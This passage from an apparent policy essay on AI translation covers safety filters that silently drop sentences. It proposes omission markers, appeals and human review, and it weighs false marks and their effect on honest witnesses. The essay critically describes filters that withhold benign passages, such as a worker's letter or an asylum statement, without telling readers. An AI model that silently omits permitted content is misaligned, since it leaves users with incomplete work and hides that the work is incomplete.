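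Providers could also make disclosing omissions a condition of using their models for translation. OpenAI is reluctant to restrict developers much, and trusts that those who impose excessive rules on users will lose customers to competitors. That works when customers can see what they are getting, but a customer who doesn't know that a sentence is missing has no reason to switch.

### Offer an appeal and a human translator

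A marker should include a way to get the missing passage. The cheapest option is to send only that passage to a dedicated translator, which is far less likely to refuse. Researchers preparing training data have already done this with text that their safety classifier flagged. The service should label the result, because its quality may be lower than the rest of the document's.

If the provider deliberately withheld the passage, sending it to another machine would defeat the purpose, so the user should be able to ask a person to review the decision. A court interpreter could show the reviewer credentials that a chatbot cannot check, and the provider could release the translation to the court alone. Under OpenAI's rules, models must never ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. This is sensible because a person planning harm can lie, but a human reviewer could check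 the interpreter's claim by telephoning the court.

The cost of human review is a serious problem for a free service with a very large number of users. Reviewers would also see distressing and confidential material, and the service might not have anyone available who reads the language. A historian translating Ottoman Turkish might wait weeks for an answer about one sentence.

Providers could limit human review to passages that affect someone's legal rights, health or safety, and offer everyone else a simple form for reporting a wrong block. The translation need not be expensive. At 20 cents a word, translating the missing sentence in the worker's letter would cost $2.20, although a professional would probably charge a minimum fee. Providers that can't offer this service can still tell users that they need a human translator and give them the exact passage to send.

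Providers seldom hear about the sentences their filters wrongly drop. A report button next to each gap would help them see the harm done by withholding too much.

### What marking costs

Marking omissions interrupts the text, and some marks will be unnecessary. A reader of a translated crime novel may find brackets in every violent scene, although most of the missing sentences would have harmed nobody. A less sensitive filter is the better remedy in such cases, because removing the marks would leave the same gaps. Film subtitles have little room for explanations, so a short symbol with a note at the end might have to be enough.

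Markers can also make people distrust an honest witness. If an official sees "flagged as violence" in an asylum seeker's statement, she may suspect the applicant of threatening someone, when he was describing what the police did to him. The marker could include a note that the filter reacts to descriptions as well as threats, but busy officials don't always read such notes.

False marks are a bigger problem when a program has to detect the gaps. Suppose one sentence is missing from a 200-sentence document. At the error rates Wang and colleagues measured for their sentence checker, the document would get on average about 1.4 false marks and at most 0.6 correct ones, so at least 70% of the marks would be wrong.

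Readers would soon learn to ignore omission markers that are often false. The service should print a marker only when a passage is confirmed missing, for example when a filter reports a block or a numbered piece comes back empty. Suspected gaps should go to an editor or appear in a separate list. Readers would see few false markers, but some real omissions would stay hidden until someone checked them.

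A general warning that the translation may be incomplete can't help anyone tell a complete letter from one with a missing sentence, because it appears on every translation. The labour inspector would see the same words on hundreds of files and have no particular reason to call about this one. A general warning would be easier to provide, though, and lawyers would probably like it. ChatGPT already has a general notice asking users to check important facts.
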